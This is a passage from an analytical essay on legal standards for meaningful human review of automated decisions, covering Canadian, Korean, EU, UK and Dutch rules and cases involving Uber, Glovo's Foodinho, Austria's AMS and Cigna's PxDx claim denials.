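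Good testing makes a wrong refusal less likely, which is a reason to reward it, but it does not reduce the harm to a person who is wrongly refused. Oddly, a department can also earn points for letting staff override the system, and those points can help remove the requirement that staff decide.

Another difficulty is that the level applies to the system rather than to each case. If one program handled the whole claim, the department would have to give the completeness check and the misconduct finding the same level. If the department split the program, each part would get its own level, and the department would have some freedom in choosing where to divide it.

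Canada's immigration department divides the work by outcome. Its software sorts visitor visa applications and approves the eligibility of routine ones, while officers decide the rest. The department says the software never refuses an application or recommends refusing it. SB 1120 allows insurers a similar division if its restrictions cover only denials, delays and changes.

Canada's directive has an advantage over a corroboration requirement because somebody assesses the system before it affects anyone, and the public can read the assessment. The level III duty also applies even if an official gave the software only minor weight. But the directive does not require the official to find support for the output. An official who accepts a finding of misconduct after a glance has formally made the final decision, but might have failed a duty to corroborate the finding.

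The directive is an internal policy rather than a statute, and does not cover companies or provinces. The applicant can ask the government to reconsider a refusal and then appeal, but those rights come from the law on Employment Insurance.

### New York and South Korea use a single threshold

New York's LOADinG Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024, originally had one threshold instead of four levels. State agencies could not use an automated system to deliver public benefits, or in other decisions that materially affected people's rights, safety or welfare, without continued "meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained in its use, and have authority to approve, deny or change its decisions.

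Amendments in early 2025 appear to have removed that duty. The remaining duties are mostly about disclosure. Agencies must list the automated tools they use in employment decisions, and the state's technology office must keep an inventory of AI systems. The law also protects public employees' existing rights under union contracts. Disclosure helps people find out that a system exists, which SB 947 does not do before a decision, but it does not give affected applicants a reviewer. Montana's HB 178 now seems to require more human review of government decisions than New York's act does.

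South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has applied since 22 January 2026, attaches extra duties to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI in listed areas that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. The areas include drinking water production and judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and duties, such as hiring and loan screening. The water agency's controller and the warehouse score could therefore both be high-impact, whereas no single California bill covered both.

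Article 34 requires businesses to have people manage and supervise high-impact AI, manage its risks, protect users and keep records of these measures. They must also have a plan to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them, as far as technically possible. The act does not specify when the supervisor must intervene, and it does not require anyone to approve individual decisions. This is closer to oversight under the EU AI Act than to Canada's level III, but the Korean act gives less detail than the EU's about what the supervisor must be able to do.

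Korea's law may also matter less in workplaces than its list of areas suggests. Its duties fall on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. An employer that only buys a scoring program for its own staff may count as a user and have no duties, whereas the EU act gives such an employer duties as a deployer. The Korean government has also reportedly treated a human final decision as a reason not to classify a system as high-impact. If so, a business could avoid the high-impact duties by having a human make the final decision, much as it could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR.

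The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and a business without proper supervision can be fined only after ignoring an order to correct the problem. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. Korea's privacy law offers more to an employee who wants a decision reconsidered. Since March 2024, it has let people refuse some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. A company that accepts the refusal must stop applying the decision or take a step such as having a person reprocess the case.

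## What makes a human review meaningful

Most laws on human oversight depend on some idea of a real review, but few define it in detail. If a company in South Korea has a person reprocess a case, for example, that person could still spend five seconds on it and confirm the result. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) argues that neither EU law deals adequately with the quality of human oversight.

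Regulators have tried to fill this gap with guidance. The EU's data protection authorities published guidelines on automated decisions in 2017. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarized those guidelines and its own guidance in 2019. According to the ICO, reviewers need "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation, must weigh and interpret it, and should not "routinely" apply it.

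The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft from 31 March, has more detail. The draft will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The Dutch data protection authority published its final guidance in July 2025. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, published a paper that September that expressly offers no legal interpretation.

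None of these documents binds a court. Respondents to the Dutch consultation asked the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, to clarify the legal status of its guidance, according to *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). An organization would still be unwise to ignore its own regulator's guidance. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has already cited its guidance in a letter to the Dutch tax administration.

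The guidance supports roughly six conditions for a meaningful review: the reviewer has authority, competence, information, time and freedom from pressure, and the review takes place before the harm occurs.

### Authority to change the outcome

A reviewer without the power to change a decision can only record a disagreement. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of Ofqual, England's exam regulator, which used an algorithm to standardize grades in 2020. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

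Formal power to override a decision is not enough either. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024), which the EDPS draws on, sets four conditions for effective oversight, including that the system must provide a way to intervene and that the reviewer must have the agency to use it. Some of Poland's job centers met only the first of these two. From 2014 to 2019, the country's job centers used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers could override the result, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above.

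The main objection to giving reviewers wide authority is that they will use it inconsistently. If 20 supervisors can each ignore the warehouse score, they may treat two employees with identical records differently, and one supervisor may spare his friends. An employer could reasonably limit reviewers to stopping a dismissal and referring it to a senior manager. This limited power should count as authority if the senior manager reads the file, but not if she always sides with the software.

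The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends setting up a formal procedure for such disagreements and letting reviewers halt the whole system if they suspect a general fault. For example, if disconnected scanners had lowered the scores of 60 warehouse employees, a reviewer could halt the system instead of having to override each score separately.

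### Competence to interpret the output

The ICO expects reviewers to have enough training to understand a system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". For example, a supervisor who does not know how the software treats missing scans cannot tell that a shift with no recorded scans lowers a worker's score.

Reviewers may also need to understand the work. A former picker would know that heavy items in one aisle take twice as long to collect, but might misread a percentile. A data analyst might have the opposite problem. A company could have the two review the file together, although this would cost more.

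The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a more basic objection in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which the EDPS quotes at length. She argued that operators are given "an impossible task" when they are asked to check that an automatic control system is working, because the system was installed to do the job better than they can.

Her objection is stronger for the water agency than for the warehouse. Nobody can recalculate a forecast from thousands of pressure readings in four seconds, but a warehouse reviewer can phone a manager and ask whether an employee was training a colleague. Reviewers need to know what the software leaves out and how it tends to fail, but they do not have to outperform it at its own task. Knowing how it fails becomes harder as software improves, because the obvious mistakes disappear first.

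An employer cannot meet the condition just by adding an explanation to the screen. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, in which incorrect recommendations accompanied by simple explanations made their treatment choices less accurate. Competence can also become outdated. The EDPS checklist recommends testing reviewers periodically without the software and revisiting the oversight procedure whenever the system changes.

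### Information beyond the output

Suppose the reviewer has full authority, good training and an hour for each case, but her screen shows only a score of 41 and a threshold of 50. Unless she already knows the employee's work, she can only repeat the software's comparison of the two numbers, so her review is not meaningful. If she does know the employee's work, the employer should record what she knew.

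It is harder to decide how much more information a reviewer needs. The ICO expects reviewers to take into account the data and factors behind the decision. In one of its examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and a human resources manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. The manager could confirm from the clock data that the flag was accurate, but could not find out whether the employee's boss had let him start late that week.

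The final Dutch guidance seems to go further. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, reviewers must consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. The manager would then probably have to ask the employee or his boss. For a dismissal, the Dutch approach is better, since the manager may be able to get the missing fact with one phone call.

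The UK regulator, the ICO, expects more of a reviewer who acts on request. According to its *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), this reviewer should consider any new evidence from the affected person as well as the original data.

An employer can give a reviewer too much information. A full personnel file may contain sick notes and old grievances, and showing them to a supervisor would invade the employee's privacy and could prejudice the supervisor against her. The EDPS recommends hiding sensitive data that the reviewer does not strictly need. But her sick leave may explain her low score. A sensible compromise would be to tell the supervisor that she had an authorized absence without giving the medical reason.

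### Enough time

A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each file can process 180 files an hour, or the warehouse's 400 yearly dismissals in about two and a quarter hours. If each file contains scanner logs for 15 shifts, she has just over a second for each shift. She may have time to see that a score is below the threshold, but not to investigate why.

Twenty seconds may be enough for another task. The EDPS contrasts checking that a photograph shows a person driving with judging whether it shows a traffic offense. The first could take a moment, while the second might require the reviewer to know the law and look closely at the image.

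The reviewer may also need less time to stop a dismissal than to confirm one. If she notices that the logs belong to another employee with the same surname, she can reject the recommendation immediately. To confirm it, she has to rule out several other explanations for the logs, such as a broken scanner or a training week. A company could therefore start with a quick check that can only clear people, then give the remaining files a longer review.

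A reviewer could meet a legal minimum time per file by opening the file and waiting, and the minimum would also waste time on simple cases. The EDPS checklist instead proposes a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during reviews, and rest periods for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. An inspector can check a workload limit more easily than a person's attention. But the checklist gives no number, so an employer could still set its limit at 180 files an hour.

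### Freedom from pressure to agree

Australia's Robodebt program compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported and produced debt notices from the differences. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy.

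Sterz and colleagues include "fitting intentions" among their conditions, meaning that the reviewer must want to reduce the risk to the people affected. Authority and training don't ensure this, because a capable supervisor may only want to meet his target. But no inspector can see his intentions, and a bored clerk who earns a bonus for each genuine error he finds might find more than a conscientious colleague would.

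The legal scholar Johann Laux starts from the opposite assumption in his 2023 work on "institutionalised distrust". He proposes arrangements that should work even if some reviewers are biased or self-interested, such as rotating reviewers, having several people decide together, and letting affected people challenge the oversight in court. This approach is more practical for employers because a company can remove a bad target more easily than it can instill good intentions. But a second reviewer adds little if both reviewers answer to a manager who wants the dismissals to go through.

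Suppose a supervisor can approve a dismissal with one click but must write a justification each time he overrides the software. This rule makes disagreeing slower than agreeing, as the 15-minute form did for the hospital doctor. But there are good reasons for it. Written reasons can expose a supervisor who spares his friends, and they help the developer find faults. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, recommends logging overrides and the reviewer's considerations.

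The rule does not necessarily make the review meaningless. A short note to the people who maintain the software puts little pressure on the supervisor to agree with its output. The same note does much more harm if it goes to a manager who counts overrides against the supervisor, especially if the supervisor fears blame for overriding software that later proves right. The employer could remove most of the imbalance by requiring an equally short reason for approvals, though supervisors may soon start pasting in the same sentence each time.

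### Review before harm occurs

The ICO requires a human to be involved before the organization applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. The Dutch authority took the same position when it fined Uber over automatic driver suspensions. Its deputy chair said "these decisions should first have been reviewed by a human" (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026).

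Some harm comes before the formal decision. If police software selects someone for arrest and search, an officer who later releases that person cannot undo the arrest. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) allows public bodies to select people automatically for closer checks without a specific law, provided that a person then reviews each case meaningfully. They must also investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, and repeat the assessment periodically. A fair reviewer cannot correct a biased selection on her own, because she never sees the people the software passed over.

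Waiting for prior review can also cause harm. If a bank's software suspects fraud at midnight and the bank must wait for someone to check the account before freezing it, the money may be gone. The bank could instead freeze the account at once and have a person check it within the hour. In the UK, the freeze would still be an automated decision if it had a significant effect, so the customer would be entitled to the safeguards. This seems fair, because the bank can act quickly without pretending that somebody reviewed the freeze first.

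A team that checks a 5% sample after the event fails this condition more clearly. It would read 20 of 400 dismissals. If 40 of the 400 were wrong, the sample would contain about two of them, and the other 38 wrongly dismissed employees would get no review. The ICO therefore does not accept spot checks as meaningful involvement.

The sample is still useful as an audit. The 20 files have nearly a nine in ten chance of including at least one of the 40 mistakes, and finding one should prompt the company to check the rest. The EDPS checklist recommends sampling decision logs and gives 10% as an example. The company could do better by checking its sample before sending any dismissal letters and holding them all back if it found an error, but nobody would have read the other 380 files.

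### A summary written by another AI system

Suppose a language model condenses a 60-page dismissal file of logs, messages and past appraisals into half a page, and the supervisor reads this summary carefully before deciding. Laux's principles would require the employer to disclose that its human oversight relies on AI, along with the data and methods involved. That disclosure would not settle whether reading the summary counts as reviewing the case.

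There is a good argument that he has. Judges and executives often base decisions on summaries that their staff write. A current model may read 60 pages more thoroughly than a supervisor with ten minutes, and it could easily detect two shifts with no scans.

But the supervisor cannot tell what the summary leaves out. If it omits the message in which a manager asked the employee to train a colleague, reading the half page carefully will not reveal the omission. The risk is greater if the model is given the score before it writes the summary, because it may then select facts that explain the score and leave out those that contradict it. If one system produces both the score and the summary, a single fault could affect both.

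An employer could reduce these problems by keeping the recommendation out of the summary and linking each statement to the original page. It could also, at little cost, have a second model make the best case for the employee. The supervisor should still open the file where the two accounts disagree, and occasionally where they agree. If he never opens it, the model's output in effect determines what evidence counts, and a lawyer could argue that he is no more involved than a lender who follows a SCHUFA score.

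### A reviewer who always agrees

Another supervisor opens every file, spends 20 minutes on it and phones the employee's manager when something is unclear. After 400 cases, she has approved every recommendation.

The Dutch authority's consultation draft suggests counting how often reviewers reject an output, as a starting point for further investigation, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its assessments in 95% of cases. The EDPS thinks such a figure may reflect trust in the tool, but it also questions whether officers are using their own judgment.

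How suspicious a perfect record looks depends on how often the software is wrong. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, there is a 37% chance that 100 files contain no errors, but only about a 2% chance that 400 files contain none. If it is wrong once in 10,000 cases, there is a 96% chance that all 400 recommendations are right, so the supervisor's record is unsurprising. But many employers do not know the error rate and may be relying on the reviewer to reveal it.

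The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a better test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. One of their conditions, "tracking", requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. By this test, if the supervisor would have refused had a file contained two blank shifts, her agreement in the other cases is a real judgment, however often she agrees.

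Planted errors can show whether the supervisor notices mistakes, which her past approvals cannot. The Dutch draft recommends deliberately introducing misleading data or outputs for this purpose. Airport security similarly projects images of fictional threats into X-ray scans. The EDPS checklist recommends such tests only where they do not affect individuals, so a planted dismissal must never reach a real employee. Crude errors will mostly test whether the supervisor is paying attention. A harder and more useful test would include a file with accurate logs but an obvious human explanation, such as a training week.

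Tracking does not always require anyone to review individual cases. Software that recorded training weeks and ignored disconnected scanners would respond to the right reasons on its own. The ICO, however, does not count designing or building a system as meaningful involvement, because the designer works long before anyone decides about a particular person. The employee has reason to want both good design, which prevents known mistakes, and a human reviewer, who may notice a mistake the designer never considered.

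The philosophers' other condition, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be the reviewer. Madeleine Elish, a researcher whom the EDPS cites, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who protects the technology by taking the blame. The Dutch draft warns organizations against shifting responsibility for the whole process onto the reviewer. If the employer gave the supervisor 20 seconds per file, the person who set that limit should answer for the errors the supervisor missed.

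### Conduct, capacity or results

These conditions combine standards of capacity (what the reviewer could have done), conduct (what she did) and results (whether errors fell). "Authority and competence" describe capacity. The ICO's draft adds a conduct standard, under which the reviewer should apply the draft's criteria to every decision about a person. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight partly by results, as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions.

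The choice matters in several of the hard cases.

| Reviewer | Capacity | Conduct | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the score | Fails | Fails | Almost certainly fails |
| Must justify each override in writing | Passes unless the burden or fear of blame is severe | Passes if he still overrides when the evidence calls for it | Depends on how many errors he lets through to avoid writing |
| Has 20 seconds per file | Fails for dismissals | Fails for dismissals | Fails unless the errors are obvious |
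| Reads an AI summary | Passes if he can open the file | Doubtful if he never opens it | May pass |
| Checks a 5% sample | Fails for the other 95% | Fails for the other 95% | May pass if the company fixes what it finds |
| Examines everything and always agrees | Passes | Passes | Unknown without a test |

If the law requires reviewers to have the capacity to intervene, a regulator can assess that capacity before the system harms anyone by reading the job description, attending the training and trying the "reject" button. Requiring capacity also leaves reviewers free to use their judgment, which suits doctors and other professionals. The EU AI Act's design duty mostly takes this approach, so a supervisor who carelessly approves everything may not put anyone in breach of it.

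Of the three, only a conduct standard settles whether anyone reviewed this employee's dismissal, so it fits Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to individual decisions. It also gives her something she can prove, particularly if the employer keeps the records that the ICO recommends. But employers will tend to record what is easy to measure, such as the number of pages opened, and supervisors will learn to produce good numbers. Close monitoring of supervisors can also be intrusive, and a diligent supervisor can still reach the wrong conclusion.

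The case for a results standard is that an elaborate review is of little use if it leaves just as many mistakes. Such a standard would also encourage companies to find out which kinds of review work. But nobody can count the mistakes without knowing the right answers. An employer can establish whether a scanner was disconnected, but a question of discretion may have no correct answer. Results are also a poor basis for judging a single dismissal. If the legality of a dismissal in March depended on error rates that the company calculated in December, neither side would know until then whether it was lawful, and a low average would not help an employee whose file nobody had opened.

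Override rates are an especially poor measure of results. A low rate may mean that the system is usually right or that reviewers approve its decisions without checking them. A high rate may mean that reviewers are alert, but the EDPS argues that a system needing frequent correction should not be in use. The ICO likewise treats regular reversals as a possible sign of a faulty system.

It would probably work best to judge individual decisions by the reviewer's conduct, with capacity as a precondition, and to use results to decide whether an organization may keep relying on its reviewers. A dismissal that nobody reviewed would fail even if the software had an excellent record. An employer whose supervisors missed most of the errors planted to test them would have to change its process, but a dismissal that one of them had investigated properly could still stand.

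Organizations are some way from meeting even the conduct standard. In a draft impact assessment for its guidance, ICO (2026) reports evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A results standard is further off. The EDPS wants standardized metrics for how well oversight works. Without them, a regulator would have to rely largely on figures each employer chose for itself.

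## How courts and regulators have judged actual reviews

A company that says a person reviewed its decisions may have to prove it. Few courts or regulators have looked closely at such a claim, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did in April 2023, in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

### Two Uber employees and a fraud alert

Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software looked for suspicious behavior, but two employees on its risk team had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver, according to *March 2021*, a case summary from WageIndicator, a foundation that tracks wages and labor law. The drivers requested information about the software under the GDPR, which entitled them to an explanation of its logic only if the decisions were solely automated. The case therefore depended on what the two employees had done.

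A district court accepted Uber's account in 2021, but the Court of Appeal was not convinced that the employees had played much more than a symbolic part in the decisions. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers. Uber also had not explained the employees' qualifications or knowledge. Three of the four drivers won. The court had too little evidence that Uber had wrongly refused the fourth driver's request, according to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati.

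Uber lost because it described a procedure without showing how its employees had applied it to these drivers. The court did not find that the employees had ignored the files. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a Leiden University law blog, include the question of whether a companion Uber judgment from the same day partly reversed the burden of proof. It would make sense to expect more evidence from the company, since the drivers could not know what happened inside its risk team.

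Requiring two people to agree is also only limited evidence of meaningful review. If both employees saw the same alert and trip data, the second could easily repeat the first one's mistake. Calling the driver might have given them information that neither had.

The Ola case concerned, among other things, a score for how likely a driver was to be committing fraud. According to WageIndicator, the court held that human involvement must be meaningful and not a token act, and that Ola had to tell the drivers enough to understand or challenge its decisions.

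These judgments entitled the drivers to information but did not restore their accounts. In October 2023, the district court found that Uber had still not properly explained its decisions to two of the drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement from the drivers' union, ADCU.

### Decisions that nobody reviewed

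The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026, following a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud. It made the same finding about temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings.

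Uber disputes part of this, saying that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The company will appeal the fine, the second largest under the GDPR, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

Even if people reviewed permanent closures for fraud, as Uber says, Uber could still have broken the law earlier in the process, because a later review does not mean a person was involved in the automatic suspension.

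The next dispute may be about decisions Uber makes far more often. In a collective claim filed in the Netherlands, WIE International alleges that Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention, in breach of Article 22. If a court agrees that these decisions significantly affect drivers, Uber would struggle to comply by having a person approve every fare.

Italy's data protection authority has fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, twice. In 2021 it fined the company €2.6 million, partly over a score that helped determine which couriers could book shifts first. Foodinho had not given couriers a proper way to reach a person, state their view and contest automated decisions.

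The second fine, €5 million in November 2024, followed a courier's death in a road accident in Florence. After he died, the platform sent him a standard message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. This message is fairly good evidence that nobody looked at the file first. The authority found that Foodinho still lacked the safeguards for automated decisions, and ordered it to rewrite the messages it sent when it blocked couriers.

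In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 after its software rejected credit card applications from people with good credit and the company failed to explain the refusals properly when they asked. Berlin's authority had fined a bank €300,000 in a similar case in 2023. Neither fine depended on a disputed human review, but the cases show that a company that automates openly still needs staff who can find out why the software refused someone.

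### Austria's advisers had the final say

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a system that predicted each job-seeker's chance of finding work and sorted people into three groups. The groups were meant to help decide what support people got, with the most expensive measures mainly for the middle group. The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020.

The AMS argued that its advisers would make the final decision. The Federal Administrative Court agreed and lifted the ban that December, but the Supreme Administrative Court overturned the ruling in December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. It held that Article 22 still applied if the score decisively guided what the adviser did, even if the adviser had the final say. It sent the case back for the lower court to determine how far the score guided advisers.

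This is hard to establish for a system that an agency has tested but not yet introduced nationally. Even if written instructions tell advisers to discuss the score with each job-seeker and change the group where necessary, advisers who are short of time or must justify each change will probably let most scores stand. A court could learn more from a few hundred real appointments than from the instructions, particularly those in which the job-seeker told the adviser something missing from the software's data.

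### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. The Cigna doctor who signed the denial letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month, according to a 2023 investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum.

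Cigna used a process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The company kept a list of tests and treatments it accepted for particular illnesses, and software flagged claims that did not match it. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor described approving 50 denials in ten seconds.

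At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours to review. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, which is the work of about 75 full-time doctors over the same two months. The former executive who developed PxDx told ProPublica that reviewing every claim by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings and that the reviews took place after patients had received care, and it denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna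 (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm".

This defense is partly reasonable. If 50 claims are for the same test with the same diagnosis code, and the policy does not cover that combination, a doctor might need to read the policy only once. But this confirms only that the claims do not match the list. It does not establish whether an individual patient needed the test, and former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patient records.

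When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although a test was the obvious way to find one. An independent doctor then read the medical record and found the test justified, seven months after van Terheyden had taken it. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, according to one of its documents.

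Cigna also measured the speed of doctors who did open files. Debby Day, who reviewed requests for coverage before treatment and worked there for nearly 15 years, said her bosses warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk being fired. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that she had been finding wrong names, wrong body parts and wrong diseases in the files. In one case, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient. Day's account shows why a court might want a reviewer's targets and warnings as well as timing data. But it is one former employee's account of a separate process, so it does not prove how doctors handled PxDx claims.

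### Where the Cigna lawsuits stand

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Most of the case concerns promises in their employers' health plans that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this requirement.

In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He rejected the reading that a plan requiring a doctor's decision lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also held that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of the California statute that reserves such denials to licensed professionals, which SB 1120 later expanded. He reasoned that, on their account, a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

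The judge was deciding whether the patients' legal claims could go ahead, so he had to assume that their allegations were true. No court has yet found that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on an insurance claim.

In the same ruling, the judge dismissed the patients' direct claims for unpaid benefits. Cigna says this was because they had identified nothing in their plans that required it to cover their care. A denial can be correct even if nobody read the file, so proving that nobody did does not by itself entitle a patient to benefits.

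Three of the six patients also lost their remaining legal claims because they could not show that PxDx had processed their cases. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produced a separate letter and that there were no such letters for these three patients. The patients suspected that Cigna often hid its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence to contradict her.

By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna and the two patients named in that filing asked the judge to give the patients until 29 October to apply for permission to represent a wider class, with the last brief due in March 2027. The existing schedule set a trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

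A separate lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict algorithm has also survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026). These cases could eventually produce the first detailed American court findings on how insurers' doctors handle software recommendations.

### Which evidence mattered

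The time reviewers spent on each file has mattered most in the Cigna case, where the figure was so low that the judge could draw a conclusion without expert evidence. A figure of three minutes would be less useful as evidence, because that might be plenty of time for a duplicate claim but far too little for a cancer treatment.

Training and qualifications mattered in the Uber case because Uber said so little about them. They are more useful as a precondition for proper review than as proof that it happened. Evidence that a supervisor attended a two-day course shows that he could have understood the score, but not what he did with it in a particular case.

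No court or regulator has decided any of these cases based on how often reviewers agreed with the automated result. The Austrian case may come closest, if the court looks at how often advisers changed a score.

Records about individuals affected the outcomes more than averages did. Three patients lost most of their claims against Cigna because they lacked three sets of letters, and Uber lost because it lacked evidence of what its employees had done in particular drivers' cases.

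### What a log can prove

Suppose the warehouse company's log shows that a supervisor approved 300 dismissals in 50 minutes, an average of ten seconds each. The supervisor says he spent more time on the difficult files. That may be true, since he could have spent five seconds on each of 290 files and about two and a half minutes on each of the other ten.

However he divided the fifty minutes, he could have spent five minutes or more on at most ten files. If comparing the score with 15 shifts of scanner logs takes at least five minutes, he did not make that comparison for at least 290 files.

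His one good reply is that the log may record only when he entered his decisions. He may have read the files on Tuesday and clicked through them on Wednesday. If so, the company's system should show that he opened the scanner logs on Tuesday. If it doesn't, he would need paper copies or notes to support his account.

A log is much weaker as proof that somebody did read, because a supervisor can leave a file open and go to lunch.

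An agreement rate of 99% would not show whether he paid attention either. If he approved 297 of the 300 recommendations, the three he rejected may have been the software's only mistakes, or just three of 30.

To tell these apart, the company could have a second reviewer investigate 50 of the approved files from scratch. If about one in ten approvals is wrong, there is less than a 1% chance that all 50 will be right. The second reviewer must be able to speak to managers and employees, or she may overlook the same training week as the supervisor.

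| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Total review time | That most files got very little time | Which files got more |
| Scanner logs opened, with times | That the data were on his screen before he decided | Whether he read them |
| Approval rate | That he sometimes disagreed | Whether he disagreed in the right cases |
| Written reasons | What he says he checked | Whether he wrote them before or after deciding, unless the system dates them |
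| Independent second look | Roughly how many mistakes he missed | Whether he reviewed a file that nobody rechecked |

### The file a California employer will need

From July 2027, a California company will need evidence about each disputed dismissal, because SB 947 shifts the burden of proof to the employer. An average review time of 20 minutes would not help the company much if the reviewer spent six seconds on the dismissed employee's file.

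The evidence must also show that the supervisor corroborated the score. Spending four minutes comparing it with the scanner logs may be enough, but spending an hour reading old appraisals is not if the supervisor finds nothing in them to support the score.

In a useful note, the reviewer might write that they opened the logs for 15 shifts at 2:10 p.m. on 2 August 2027, found two with no scans, learned that the scanner had been disconnected, and recalculated the average without those two shifts. They would also give the new average, name the manager who confirmed that the employee had no other duties that month, and explain why they still considered the score accurate. Writing this might take ten minutes, but a note that only reads "Reviewed and corroborated", pasted into 300 files, would be almost useless.

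The system should date the note automatically, before the dismissal letter goes out, because an enforcer will reasonably suspect an explanation written after a complaint. The employer should also keep the underlying logs, because a note about two blank shifts is hard to check without them. California's civil rights regulations already require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

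An employer that says it did not rely primarily on the score needs other evidence, preferably from before the score existed. If the score is from July, a colleague's written complaint from May can support that defense. A complaint that the supervisor requested after seeing the score is less convincing, although it might help corroborate the decision.

Missing letters helped Cigna, but they would not give a California employer the same advantage under SB 947. An employee who never received a notice does not lose her case for that reason, because the enforcer needs to show only that the employer used the system to make the decision. If the employer relied primarily on the score, the missing notice is itself a violation.

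Companies should also keep records of refusals. If the supervisor rejected three recommendations because of broken scanners, those files show that he had the authority to refuse and used it. They would also make it harder to explain why he approved a fourth file if the log showed the same fault in it.

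## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

An employer may be able to prove that a supervisor spent 20 minutes on a file and had authority to refuse the dismissal. That would not show whether such supervisors make fewer mistakes than the software would alone. Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, argues that people generally oversee software badly, and that laws requiring human oversight can therefore cause harm.

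### Green's argument

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents, including 23 laws and bills, that call for human oversight of government software. They take three approaches: restricting decisions that software makes alone, letting a person override the software, and requiring the oversight to be "meaningful".

His first premise is that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. They accept bad recommendations, and they are often wrong when they reject a recommendation. Judges in several parts of the United States, for example, frequently override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

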